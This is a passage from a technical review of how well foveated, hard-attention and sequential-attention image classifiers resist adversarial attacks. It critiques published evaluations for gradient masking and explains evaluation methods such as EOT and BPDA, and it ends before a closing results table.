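Mukherjee and colleagues' second reason is that a perturbation affects some parts of an image more than others, so some fixation points still lead to the correct label. They illustrate this with FALcon by marking every starting point on an image with the label it leads to. Fewer points lead to the correct label on attacked images, but several usually still do. In one picture, they placed the starting points by hand, and most led to the correct label. In a picture of a goldfish, only a point near the head did.

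Mukherjee and colleagues also scored FALcon by a more lenient rule that counts an image as correct if any of its candidate boxes gives the right label. Under PGD, this raises accuracy from 49.8% to 53.8% with the ResNet-34 surrogate and from 31.7% to 37.5% with the ResNet-50 surrogate. A working system could not use this rule because it would have to know the right label to choose the right box. Extra guesses would also help on clean images, but they give no clean accuracy under this rule.

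Even this lenient rule adds only 4 to 6 points, so unused fixation points explain little of the difference between FALcon and the plain network. Their benefit may also depend on the attacker having prepared for a single view. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can change the pixels around every fixation point by the full ε. Several fixation points make the attack harder only where their crops overlap and fooling the network on each crop requires opposite changes to the same pixels. Under an L2 budget, the attacker would have to divide the perturbation between the crops, so using several fixation points could help more.

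### Direct attacks on hard attention

Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019) attacked hard-attention models directly in *Saccader*. They built their own model, also called Saccader, to make image classifiers easier to interpret, since the glimpses show which parts of an image contributed to the answer. Its classification network processes patches of 77 by 77 pixels at 361 possible positions, spaced 8 pixels apart. A second network with a wide view of the image ranks the positions. Saccader takes each glimpse at the highest-ranked position it has not yet used, then averages the class scores from several glimpses.

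Training with REINFORCE is difficult at first on this task, because a policy that starts with poor locations seldom earns a reward. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le therefore first trained the policy to rank positions by the strength of the class scores there, and then used reinforcement learning with six glimpses. On clean images, a few glimpses at random places gave much lower accuracy than glimpses chosen by the policy.

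The adversarial tests, reported in the paper's appendix, used an L∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the budget in the tests of GFNet and FALcon. PGD ran for up to 300 steps, with gradients from the classification network. The gradient-free attack SPSA could make up to 819,200 predictions per image. The test set contained 3,906 ImageNet photographs, and the table shows the accuracies in per cent. DRAM is an older hard-attention model. BagNet is a patch classifier like the one in Saccader, but it averages its scores over all positions instead of choosing some.

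| Model | No attack | SPSA | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | 70.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| DRAM | 66.6 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| BagNet | 72.0 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

For every model, at least one attack reduces accuracy to below 1%. Saccader's accuracy falls to 0.2%, or about eight photographs classified correctly. The missing part of the gradient evidently did not protect it, because changing the pixels inside the crops was enough to cause the errors. Even a single patch with three colour channels gives the attacker 17,787 values to change.

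BagNet shows why it is useful to run both attacks. Its accuracy is 5.5% under PGD but 0.6% under SPSA, so PGD must have missed some adversarial images, and the 5.5% is not evidence of robustness.

Elsayed, Kornblith and Le conclude that hard attention by itself provides no meaningful robustness. Kiritani and Ono had this conclusion in mind when they called square glimpses an inadequate defence. This result applies to models that choose glimpse locations deterministically, as Saccader does in testing. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le accept that choosing locations randomly might add some robustness, and they warn that a non-differentiable choice may make adversarial training harder.

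### Sequential attention with adversarial training

Soft attention avoids that difficulty. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, combined it with adversarial training in a model they call S3TA. A ResNet with 152 layers processes the whole image once and produces features at 28 by 28 positions. At each position (i, j), the model splits the features into a key k, which it uses for matching, and a value v, which holds the content to pass on. A recurrent network then sends out a query q, and the model calculates

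aᵢⱼ = exp(q · kᵢⱼ) / Σₘₙ exp(q · kₘₙ)

answer = Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ

The weights *a* form an attention map over the image. The answer goes back into the recurrent network, which uses it to form its next query. S3TA sends four queries at each step and outputs class scores after the last step. Every position has the same resolution at every step, so S3TA has no fovea and the experiment tests repeated looking without uneven sampling.

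The L∞ budget was 16/255, four times the usual limit. In the main tests, the attacker had to make the network output a specific wrong class, which Zoran and colleagues picked at random. This is much harder than causing any mistake, so the accuracies are higher than they would be under the attacks in earlier sections. They trained most of their networks on 10-step PGD attacks and a few on 30-step ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the number after S3TA is the count of attention steps.

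| Network | Attack steps in training | No attack | 10 attack steps | 100 attack steps | 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.7 | 53.5 | 36.9 | 29.5 |
| S3TA-2 | 10 | 72.3 | 55.1 | 40.1 | 34.0 |
| S3TA-4 | 10 | 72.5 | 56.8 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| S3TA-8 | 10 | 72.1 | 56.0 | 42.6 | 38.5 |
| S3TA-16 | 10 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 44.2 | 38.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.6 | 53.3 | 39.6 | 36.2 |
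| S3TA-16 | 30 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 47.2 | 46.1 |

The ResNet-152 rows are for networks that also had adversarial training, so they show how much attention adds to it. Against a 1,000-step attack, 16 steps of attention raise accuracy by 9.2 points with the shorter adversarial training and by 9.9 points with the longer. The longer training itself adds about 7 points with or without attention, but it lowers clean accuracy by 7 to 8 points, whereas attention raises clean accuracy slightly.

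Zoran and colleagues did not report an S3TA network without adversarial training, so their results do not show that attention provides any robustness by itself. Some of the 5-point gain from ResNet-152 to S3TA-2 could also come from changes other than attention. S3TA keeps a map of 28 by 28 positions where a standard ResNet ends with 7 by 7, and they trained it with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. The further 5-point gain from 2 to 16 steps is better evidence that repeated looking helps, since those networks have the same number of parameters.

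Zoran and colleagues describe the relation between attack steps and attention steps as a "computational race". S3TA-16 is more accurate under 1,000 attack steps than ResNet-152 is under 100 (38.7% against 36.9%). But returns diminish for both attacker and defender. Under the longest attack, going from 2 to 4 attention steps adds 4 points of accuracy, while going from 4 to 16 adds less than 1. Increasing the attack from 10 to 100 steps lowers S3TA-16's accuracy by about 13 points, going from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by about 5 more, and further steps hardly change the result. Zoran and colleagues also trained a separate network for each number of attention steps, so the table does not show that a defender could respond to a stronger attack by giving an already trained network more attention steps.

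They also ran untargeted attacks of 200 steps, which succeed if they cause any mistake. At the standard limit of 4/255, S3TA-16 was 46.8% accurate and ResNet-152 was 39.7%. At 16/255, accuracy fell to 9.8% and 6.3%. Attention still helps in the usual ImageNet test, where R-Blur's accuracy is zero, but it adds only 7 points to the accuracy from adversarial training alone. Another defence, which modified adversarial training and used no sequential attention, did equally well at 4/255, with 47.0%.

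The gradients pass through all of S3TA's attention steps, which makes these results more reliable than those from transfer attacks. Zoran and colleagues note that PGD may not be the best attack for a sequential model, and that they used it with many steps for lack of a better one. To check for gradient masking, they ran SPSA on 1,000 images. S3TA-16 kept 59.6% accuracy, far more than under PGD, which is expected if the gradients are sound. But SPSA also barely harmed the other networks, so it was probably too weak to find adversarial images that PGD had missed.

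The perturbations suggest that S3TA uses features spread over larger areas. Those made for the adversarially trained ResNet-152 mostly consisted of small, disconnected details, while those made for S3TA often contained a large, recognisable part of the target class, such as the head of a beaver on a picture of a wallet. Zoran and colleagues suggest that this happens because each attention map collects information from a large part of the image. In one example, the perturbation left the bird in the photograph largely unchanged but made some branches in the background slightly resemble a bloodhound. Some of the attention moved to the branches, and the network gave the wrong label.

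## Foveated transformers and image reconstruction

Most of the classifiers so far are convolutional networks, which require a regular grid of pixels. A vision transformer typically cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It can take any number of tokens, so a designer can foveate an image by using fewer of them for the periphery. In every layer, self-attention compares each token with all 196 and updates it with a weighted sum of their content. This takes 196², or 38,416, comparisons, and halving the number of tokens cuts that to a quarter. Much of the work on foveated transformers aims mainly to improve efficiency.

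Some foveated transformers average peripheral tokens together, some skip tokens, and some use wider patches in the periphery. Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and gives it an image reconstructed from a few foveated glimpses. Reconstruction has reached higher accuracies at the usual ImageNet perturbation limit than the retinal warp or R-Blur, but its original tests did not include a gradient attack through the complete system.

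### Averaging peripheral tokens

*FoveaTer* (Jonnalagadda, Wang and colleagues, 2021) places a foveation module between a small convolutional network and a transformer. The convolutional network turns the image into a 14 by 14 grid of feature vectors. The module keeps the vectors in a 3 by 3 square around the fixation point and averages the others over blocks of 5 by 5 and, further out, 7 by 7. This leaves 22 tokens, nine from the fovea and 13 from the periphery. The largest blocks cover an area 112 pixels wide, half the width of the image. A second version arranges the blocks in rings and sectors, which is closer to biology but slower.

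The model makes five fixations during training and keeps the foveal tokens from earlier ones. It therefore processes 22 tokens at the first fixation, 31 at the second and 58 at the fifth. The total is 200, about the same as the 196 of an ordinary transformer. It chooses each new fixation point from the attention in its last layer:

Aₙ = 0.5 · Aₙ₋₁ + Cₙ

next fixation point = the location where Aₙ − Rₙ is highest

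Here Cₙ is the attention map at fixation n, and Aₙ adds the attention from earlier fixations at half weight. Rₙ is 16 at places the fovea has already covered and 0 elsewhere, which makes the model less likely to fixate on the same place twice.

The periphery matters more than the fovea for accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. The full model classified 76.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly after five fixations, compared with 72.6% without foveal tokens and 62.9% without peripheral tokens.

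Jonnalagadda and colleagues report that the foveated model was more accurate under PGD attack than a baseline without pooling, whichever block shape it used. This advantage is hard to interpret because, as with hard attention, a standard PGD attack has no gradient for moving the fixation points.

Averaging features also removes less of a perturbation than averaging pixels. Averaging pixels cancels a perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε along a row. But a convolutional filter that subtracts the second pixel in each pair from the first outputs +2ε for every pair, and averaging those outputs still gives 2ε. FoveaTer's convolutional network processes the whole image at full detail before any pooling, so it can turn fine patterns into feature shifts that pooling doesn't remove.

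### Skipping tokens

The Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT) selects tokens without making a sequence of fixations. Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues built it by adding two modules to every block of DeiT, a standard vision transformer (*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, 2026).

The first module passes the tokens through two small convolutions in a row, producing three versions of each token that draw on progressively wider surroundings. It combines parts of all three into the queries, keys and values for self-attention. The second module calculates two scores from each query. If the first score is higher, the token counts as a fixation point and the block processes it. Otherwise the token skips the block unchanged, and the next block decides again. With 196 tokens and 12 blocks, the model makes about 2,350 of these decisions per image.

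Comparing two scores gives no useful gradient, so Akkaya and colleagues trained the model with the Gumbel-softmax method. This method adds random noise to the scores and selects the higher one, but calculates gradients as if the choice were gradual. They also penalised the model when the share of selected tokens differed from a target. With a target of 50%, the model selected 56% of tokens on average and needed about 35% less computation than DeiT. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 81.9%, compared with 80.9% for DeiT.

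As Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge, FDT uses the same three scales at every location, and nothing becomes coarser with eccentricity. It therefore has no fovea in the usual sense, and their results are evidence about selecting tokens more than about retinal sampling.

### What the 27% gain measures

Akkaya and colleagues state that FDT improves robustness to adversarial attacks by an average of 27% over DeiT. This is a relative gain, with average accuracy rising 7 percentage points, from 26.3% to 33.3%. The average also includes a test with random noise, which is not an attack. Without that test, average accuracy rises slightly more, from 22.3% to 29.7%.

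They tested the models on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and trained each one three times. The table gives the mean accuracies in per cent for the small version of each network, with token targets of 20%, 50% and 100% for FDT. All limits are L∞ unless stated otherwise. The attack names come from a standard software library. Most of the attacks are variants of PGD or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

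| Attack | Limit | Steps | DeiT | FDT, 20% | FDT, 50% | FDT, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 80.9 | 75.4 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 1 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| FFGSM (random start) | 8/255 | 1 | 21.9 | 32.0 | 24.9 | 34.7 |
| EOTPGD (averaged gradients) | 8/255 | 1 | 20.8 | 38.7 | 29.1 | 31.5 |
| TPGD (different loss) | 8/255 | 3 | 28.0 | 54.3 | 37.5 | 36.6 |
| RFGSM (random start) | 8/255 | 10 | 18.7 | 27.6 | 21.4 | 31.0 |
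| BIM (no random start) | 8/255 | 10 | 6.5 | 41.5 | 17.9 | 11.8 |
| MIFGSM (momentum) | 8/255 | 10 | 0.9 | 16.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| APGD | 8/255 | 10 | 8.9 | 46.7 | 15.2 | 7.1 |
| APGDT (targeted) | 8/255 | 10 | 10.3 | 54.6 | 22.0 | 9.6 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 5 | 0.8 | 18.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| PGD | L2, 1.0 | 5 | 42.7 | 63.8 | 57.9 | 53.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | L2, no fixed limit | 50 | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 72.2 |

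An average over attacks is a poor measure of robustness, because an attacker can use whichever attack works best. At 8/255, the 50% model's robust accuracy is at most 3.1%, its accuracy under the momentum attack, and DeiT's is at most 0.9%. The 7-point gain comes largely from attacks that fail on many images where a successful change was possible. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, leaves even the undefended DeiT with 67.4% accuracy.

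The PGD attack with a limit of 0.1 has a similar problem. Its five steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by only 10/255 in total, while the limit is 25.5/255. Much of each perturbation therefore comes from the random starting point. This probably explains why the 20% model does slightly better under this attack than under the momentum attack, even though the momentum attack's limit is less than a third as large.

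The 20% model looks by far the most robust, but it shows a classic sign of gradient masking because a single-step attack lowers its accuracy more than ten-step attacks do. FFGSM takes one step and reduces its accuracy to 32.0%, while BIM and APGD take ten steps within the same limit and leave it at 41.5% and 46.7%. As expected, the ten-step attacks are stronger than FFGSM against DeiT and the 50% model.

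The selection step is a likely cause. Akkaya and colleagues ran all the attacks on the model in its normal operating mode, which compares the two scores directly, so the attacks did not differentiate through the selection. They had a differentiable version of the selection from training but did not use it for the attacks. EOTPGD could not make up for this because it averaged two gradients of a model whose selections do not vary between runs.

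Results for the 100% model support this explanation. It processes every token, so selection cannot interfere with its gradients, and its accuracy under APGD is 7.1%, slightly below DeiT's. As the target falls from 100% to 20%, accuracy under APGD rises to 46.7%. Skipping tokens may well remove some of the perturbation too, but the results of these attacks cannot separate that benefit from the effect of the missing gradients. All the attacks used gradients from the model under test, so a transfer attack from DeiT or a gradient-free attack would have been a useful check.

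### Reconstructing the image before classification

SAFER-AiD, the defence by Liu and colleagues, works with an existing classifier without retraining it. It discards most of the attacked image and uses a network trained on clean photographs to fill in the gaps.

1. Divide the image into 16 squares, each 56 pixels wide, and choose one at random as the fovea.
2. Keep every pixel in that square and a random 6% of the pixels elsewhere.
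3. Pass this glimpse to a recurrent convolutional network, which updates its memory and produces a reconstruction of the whole image.
4. Let a policy network choose the next square from the recurrent network's memory, excluding squares it has already used, and draw a new random set of peripheral pixels.
5. After three glimpses, give the final reconstruction to the classifier.

Three glimpses reveal three of the 16 squares completely. A pixel in any other square has a 17% chance (1 − 0.94³) of appearing in at least one glimpse. On average, the system therefore reads about 33% of the pixels and infers the rest. The sampling does no averaging, so the pixels the system reads keep their full perturbation, and only the reconstruction network can remove any of it.

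Liu and colleagues trained that network first, with random foveal squares. Its loss initially measured squared pixel errors, then gave increasing weight to structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas. They then froze the network and trained the policy by reinforcement learning. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, made negative if the answer was wrong. The two stages took about 13 hours in total on one graphics card. The defence hardly affected the accuracy of one large vision transformer on clean images, but convolutional classifiers lost somewhat more accuracy.

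### How far the attacks reached

Most of the evidence for SAFER-AiD comes from transfer attacks. Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on four undefended vision transformers and applied them to other networks, using an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs that all the target networks classified correctly before the attack. Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) is a transfer attack designed for transformers, and MI-FGSM is the momentum attack. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over seven target networks.

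| Source of the perturbation | TGR: no defence / random squares / learned squares | MI-FGSM: no defence / random squares / learned squares |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 28.7 / 46.5 / 50.3 | 27.5 / 35.4 / 38.9 |
| PiT-B | 10.5 / 20.2 / 24.6 | 38.1 / 44.5 / 47.7 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 7.2 / 16.2 / 20.5 | 18.6 / 27.2 / 31.5 |
| Visformer-S | 22.2 / 31.9 / 36.2 | 30.2 / 38.0 / 41.8 |

The full defence adds 13.3 to 21.6 percentage points under TGR and 9.6 to 12.9 under MI-FGSM. Random squares provide most of this gain, and the learned policy adds only 3 to 4 points more. Those extra points may not reflect robustness, because the policy is rewarded for better classification in general and the reconstructions of clean images might improve by as much. The attacker in these tests had no access to the defence, so the results are comparable to those for crops applied to perturbations made for the whole image.

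The gradient-free attack was SPSA. At 16/255, the defence raised average accuracy over six classifiers from 32.7% to 47.9%, a gain of 15.2 points. But the attack was weak, since undefended classifiers kept 32.7% accuracy at four times the usual perturbation limit. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le's SPSA attack reduced an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy to almost zero at 2/255. Liu and colleagues also do not make clear whether their attack queried the complete defended system or the classifier alone, which greatly affects how to interpret the gain.

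The test closest to an adaptive attack used 25-step APGD. Liu and colleagues replaced the policy with five hand-picked fixation points, which let them run a white-box attack on the rest of the framework. The gradients would then have passed through both the reconstruction network and the classifier. Liu and colleagues also tested the full system under the same type of attack, but without gradients through its policy. The accuracies below are in per cent.

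| System | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no defence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, preset fixations | 23.3 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-18, learned fixations | 28.6 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-50, no defence | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, preset fixations | 51.3 | 47.7 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-50, learned fixations | 55.4 | 51.9 | 40.4 |

With ResNet-50, both versions beat the adversarially trained network, which scored 30.8% at 4/255 in the same comparison. This would be remarkable for a defence without adversarial training, but with ResNet-18 the same defence keeps only 6.2% at that limit. This 30-point gap is far larger than the usual difference in accuracy between the two classifiers. The attack may have worked less well on ResNet-50, which kept 7.1% at 1/255 even without a defence.

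The random choice of peripheral pixels is another reason. If the model takes one glimpse at each of the five preset points, about half of all pixels appear in no glimpse. A gradient from one such draw is zero for those pixels, so the attacker can't use it to work out how to change them, even though another draw may well include them. Averaging gradients over many draws would fix this, but Liu and colleagues do not mention doing so.

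They state that the system's non-differentiable parts inherently defend it against gradient-based attacks, which describes gradient masking. But they accept that this test does not fairly measure what the policy contributes. The 3 to 5 point lead of learned fixations over preset ones is therefore not evidence that moving the fovea improves robustness.

### Foveated input for pretrained models

FoveaTer and FDT both required training a transformer with foveation built in. Blauch and colleagues instead adapted an existing transformer for their front end, FOVI. They used DINOv3, a family of vision transformers pretrained on a very large collection of images.

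FOVI samples the image at points that become sparser away from the point of fixation, and places them on a curved surface where they are evenly spaced, as on the cortex. It then groups neighbouring points into 64 patches with about the same number of points each, so peripheral patches cover more of the image. FOVI also adjusts the pretrained filters to fit each patch while keeping them upright, so a filter for vertical edges detects vertical edges in every patch. To adapt the transformer, Blauch and colleagues trained small additions to the patch filters and to the first half of the layers, leaving the original weights unchanged.

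The larger model reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet from a single fixation with 3,976 sampled points. The original model reached 87.1% with 50,176 pixels and three times the computation. Foveation itself contributed little to this result. In the smaller model, foveated sampling scored 70.0%, an evenly shrunken image 69.3% and a log-polar image 64.3%. Blauch and colleagues suggest that the log-polar version scored lower because its filters change orientation across the image, which makes it harder to reuse what the model learned in pretraining.

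The main experiments by Blauch and colleagues measure accuracy and the amount of computation, not adversarial robustness. An attack would be easy to set up, since gradients pass through the sampling at any given fixation point. If the feature-learning explanation is right, the gain in robustness should be smaller here than for a network trained on foveated images from the start, because they chose their method partly to preserve the features that DINOv3 had learned from ordinary images.

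## Attacks through the transform and across random fixations

Many of the attacks on foveated models were incomplete. Some had no gradient for the choice of fixation point, some used a single random draw although the model makes a new one each time, and some did not use the model's gradients at all. Attackers have had standard methods for addressing most of these gaps since 2018. The appropriate method depends on whether the transform is fixed, random, or contains a step without a useful gradient.

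### Known fixation points

Suppose the attacker knows the sampling transform and all K fixation points, as with the five preset points of the retinal warp. The model applies the matrix Aₖ for each point, runs the network f, and averages the scores:

S(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ f(Aₖx)

∇S(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ Aₖᵀ ∇f(Aₖx)

The second line is the exact gradient of the averaged score. Computing it takes K passes through the network per attack step.

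Averaging over fixation points can weaken an attack, as a made-up example with a linear model, two pixels and two fixation points shows. The score of a wrong class has gradient (1, 2) at the first fixation point and (1, −3) at the second, both measured on the original pixels. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. An attacker who targets one view at a time can raise the score by up to 3ε at the first point and 4ε at the second. The averaged gradient is (1, −0.5), so the attacker can raise the average score by only 1.5ε.

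| Perturbation | Shift at the first point | Shift at the second point | Shift of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε(1, 1), best for the first point | 3ε | −2ε | 0.5ε |
| ε(1, −1), best for the second point and for the average | −ε | 4ε | 1.5ε |
| ε(1, 0) | ε | ε | ε |

Averaging does weaken the attack here, because the two views need opposite changes to the second pixel. If both had needed a change in the same direction, the best perturbation would have moved the average by 3.5ε. But an evaluator who attacks only the first view exaggerates the benefit, because that perturbation moves the first view by 3ε and the average by only 0.5ε. The best perturbation against the average moves it by 1.5ε.

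A model that picks one of the two points at random can be easier or harder to fool than one that averages over both. If the correct class leads by 2ε at both points, no perturbation can change the averaged model's answer, but ε(1, −1) changes the random model's answer whenever it picks the second point. If the lead is 1.2ε, the same perturbation always fools the averaged model, but the random model still answers correctly half the time, and no perturbation can fool it at both points. Random fixation and averaging over fixations are therefore separate defences, and testing one reveals little about the other.

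### Averaging over random draws

When the fixation points are random, the attacker usually knows how the model draws them but not which ones it will draw next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a perturbation that does the most damage on average over the distribution p of fixation points:

maximise E[ L( f(A_l(x + δ)), y ) ] over l drawn from p, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker cannot compute this average exactly, so each step of PGD draws K fresh fixation points and averages their gradients:

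xᵢ₊₁ = Clip( xᵢ + λ · sign( (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L( f(A_lₖ xᵢ), y ) ) )

For a model that itself averages several random glimpses before answering, one draw means one complete set of glimpses.

The attack can fail if it uses too few draws. In the two-pixel case, if each fixation point has a probability of one half, the second pixel's average gradient is −0.5, so the attack should lower that pixel. But a single draw gives a gradient of either +2 or −3, and the sign function discards the difference in size.

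| Draws per step | Chance that the second pixel moves the wrong way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 16 | 23% |
| 64 | about 5% |

With four draws, the pixel drifts in the right direction, so a long attack can make up for noisy steps. If the attack uses only one draw, the pixel moves up and down without any overall drift, however long the attack runs. The first pixel still moves correctly, and the attack ends with an average shift of ε instead of 1.5ε. Running more steps, as Kiritani and Ono did against their recurrent log-polar model, therefore can't replace averaging over draws.

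Another reason an attack on SAFER-AiD needs many draws is that the gradient is zero for every pixel the system does not read. Outside the squares that the system reads completely, the attacker lacks a gradient for 83% of the pixels after one run, 16% after 10 runs and 1% after 25.

EOT is not always necessary. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes ensembles that pick a network at random. Ordinary PGD worked very well when the networks shared an architecture and had only standard training, because the perturbations it found fooled all of them. Ensembles of more diverse networks could withstand PGD when it was run without EOT. Evaluators seldom know which situation they face, so they should increase the number of EOT draws until accuracy stops falling.

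### Images that survive a change of view

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT to attack classifiers in the physical world, where the camera's position changes between photographs. Their version does not set an L∞ limit. It maximises

E[ log P(y_t | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

where t is a random transformation, x′ the altered image and y_t the wrong class that the attacker wants. Here λ is a weight, not a step size, and d measures the difference in colour between the transformed images, using a colour space in which equal distances look about equally large to people.

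They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class. The transformations rotated an image by up to 22.5° either way, scaled it by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, moved it anywhere within the frame, changed its brightness and added noise. The classifier was right 70.0% of the time on average over 1,000 random transformations of each original photograph. For the adversarial versions, it was right 0.9% of the time and gave the target class 96.4% of the time.

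The same procedure works for solid objects, because a rendered view is also a matrix times the object's surface pattern, plus a background. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and photographed it 100 times from different positions. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in 2. The attack was less successful with a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, which was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10.

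They cite Luo and colleagues' cropping paper as evidence that standard adversarial images often stop working after minor transformations. They attribute this to a weakness of the standard attacks, which did not take the transformations into account, and conclude that randomly transforming the input does not make a classifier secure.

Athalye and colleagues found, however, that an image generally needs a larger perturbation to stay adversarial under a wider range of transformations, and they acknowledge that EOT fails if the range is too wide or the budget too small. Their largest scaling factor is at most 1.6 times the smallest. The retinal warp samples about three times as densely at the centre as at the edge, measured along a radius, so moving the fixation point can change a detail's size much more. Their success rates cannot be used to predict what an attacker could achieve against the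 warp at 4/255, because they balanced visibility against success instead of fixing a budget.

### Steps without a useful gradient

Some defences contain an operation, such as rounding, that blocks gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, and the classifier gives one pixel a weight of 2. If that pixel's value is 0.44, it rounds to 0.4, and a tiny change to the value does not affect the score. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD does not change the pixel. But raising the value to 0.46 makes it round to 0.5, which raises the score by 0.2. Without rounding, the same change would raise the score by only 0.04.

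Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real operation g when computing the scores, but pretends during the gradient calculation that it was a smooth function resembling g. If g changes the image only slightly, the simplest substitute is a function that leaves the image alone:

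∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In the rounding example, the attacker now gets a gradient of 2 for the pixel and increases its value until it crosses 0.45. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that the attacker must still use the real operation to compute the scores. Using the substitute for both the scores and the gradients made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

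This substitute is a poor fit for a retinal warp, as in Vuyyuru and colleagues' check for masking. An attacker has no reason to use it there because the exact gradient is available. BPDA is more useful when the model makes a discrete choice. Against the Foveated Dynamic Transformer, for example, an attacker could keep the hard selection of tokens when running the model and compute gradients with the smooth version used in training.

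Even a fully differentiable model can mask its gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports unusually strong masking in models with a differentiable convolutional front end. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe another cause. When a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next, the chain behaves like one extremely deep network, and its gradients can vanish or explode. Glimpse models and image reconstruction both have this recurrent structure, so their gradients may not help an attacker even when software can compute them.

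### What the methods did to earlier defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all with claims of some robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for the defences most similar in design to foveated models.

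| Defence | Dataset | Earlier accuracy under attack | After the new attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0.0 | EOT |
| Strongest of five input transformations | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 | EOT and BPDA |
| Restoring the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 | BPDA |
| Coarse encoding of pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 | BPDA |

The budget was an L∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8/255, except for the input transformations, which the attack changed under an L2 limit.

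Random resizing and padding is the defence most similar to a random fixation point. It enlarges an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size below 331 and places it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels wide, which allows about 12,500 arrangements. Its designers had attacked a small, fixed set of arrangements and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. EOT draws a few new arrangements at every step instead of going through them all, and the resulting perturbations also work on arrangements that the attacker never drew. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

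Cropping and rescaling was one of the five input transformations, and EOT alone defeated it. The paper gives no separate accuracy for it, only the 0% for the strongest of the five. The perturbation size for that result is also unclear, because the text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel, equivalent to 13/255, while the summary table lists 0.005.

PixelDefend, the earlier defence in the third row, resembles SAFER-AiD. Both pass the attacked image through a network trained to model clean images, and both sets of designers considered an attack on the complete system impractical. Approximate gradients nevertheless reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%. SAFER-AiD additionally discards pixels at random, so an attacker would have to combine BPDA with EOT, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did against the two transformations that were both random and non-differentiable.

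The coarse encoding is an example of a masked model combined with adversarial training. Its designers reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but the new attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieved roughly 50%. The network had trained on perturbations from a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist strong ones. A foveated model runs the same risk if it trains on attacks with a missing gradient.

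### A multi-resolution ensemble with random jitter

The closest recent test of these ideas concerns a defence based partly on eye movements. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) point out that the eye makes tiny involuntary movements, called microsaccades, of about 2 to 100 minutes of arc. Since the fovea resolves about 1 minute of arc, even the smallest shifts the image by at least one of the eye's "pixels". Microsaccades are usually thought to keep the image from fading, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that these movements also make vision more robust.

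Their classifier works on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equally tiny pictures.

1. Shrink the 32 by 32 image to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarge each version back to 32, and stack them with the original as 12 colour channels.
2. Give each version its own random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction, and small random changes in contrast and colour.
3. Pass the stack through a ResNet with 152 layers. Simple linear classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each produce their own class scores.
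4. Combine these scores by a rule called CrossMax.

The last two steps rest on the observation that a perturbation aimed at a network's final layer hardly affects the predictions from its early and middle layers. If the layers' scores were simply averaged, an attacker could succeed by pushing one layer's score to an extreme. CrossMax prevents this by first subtracting each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers from all of that class's values. Finally, it takes the third-highest resulting value for each class, or the median when it combines separate networks.

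Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the system with a version of AutoAttack adapted to random models, at the usual CIFAR limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy without adversarial training, in per cent. A self-ensemble combines the layers of one network.

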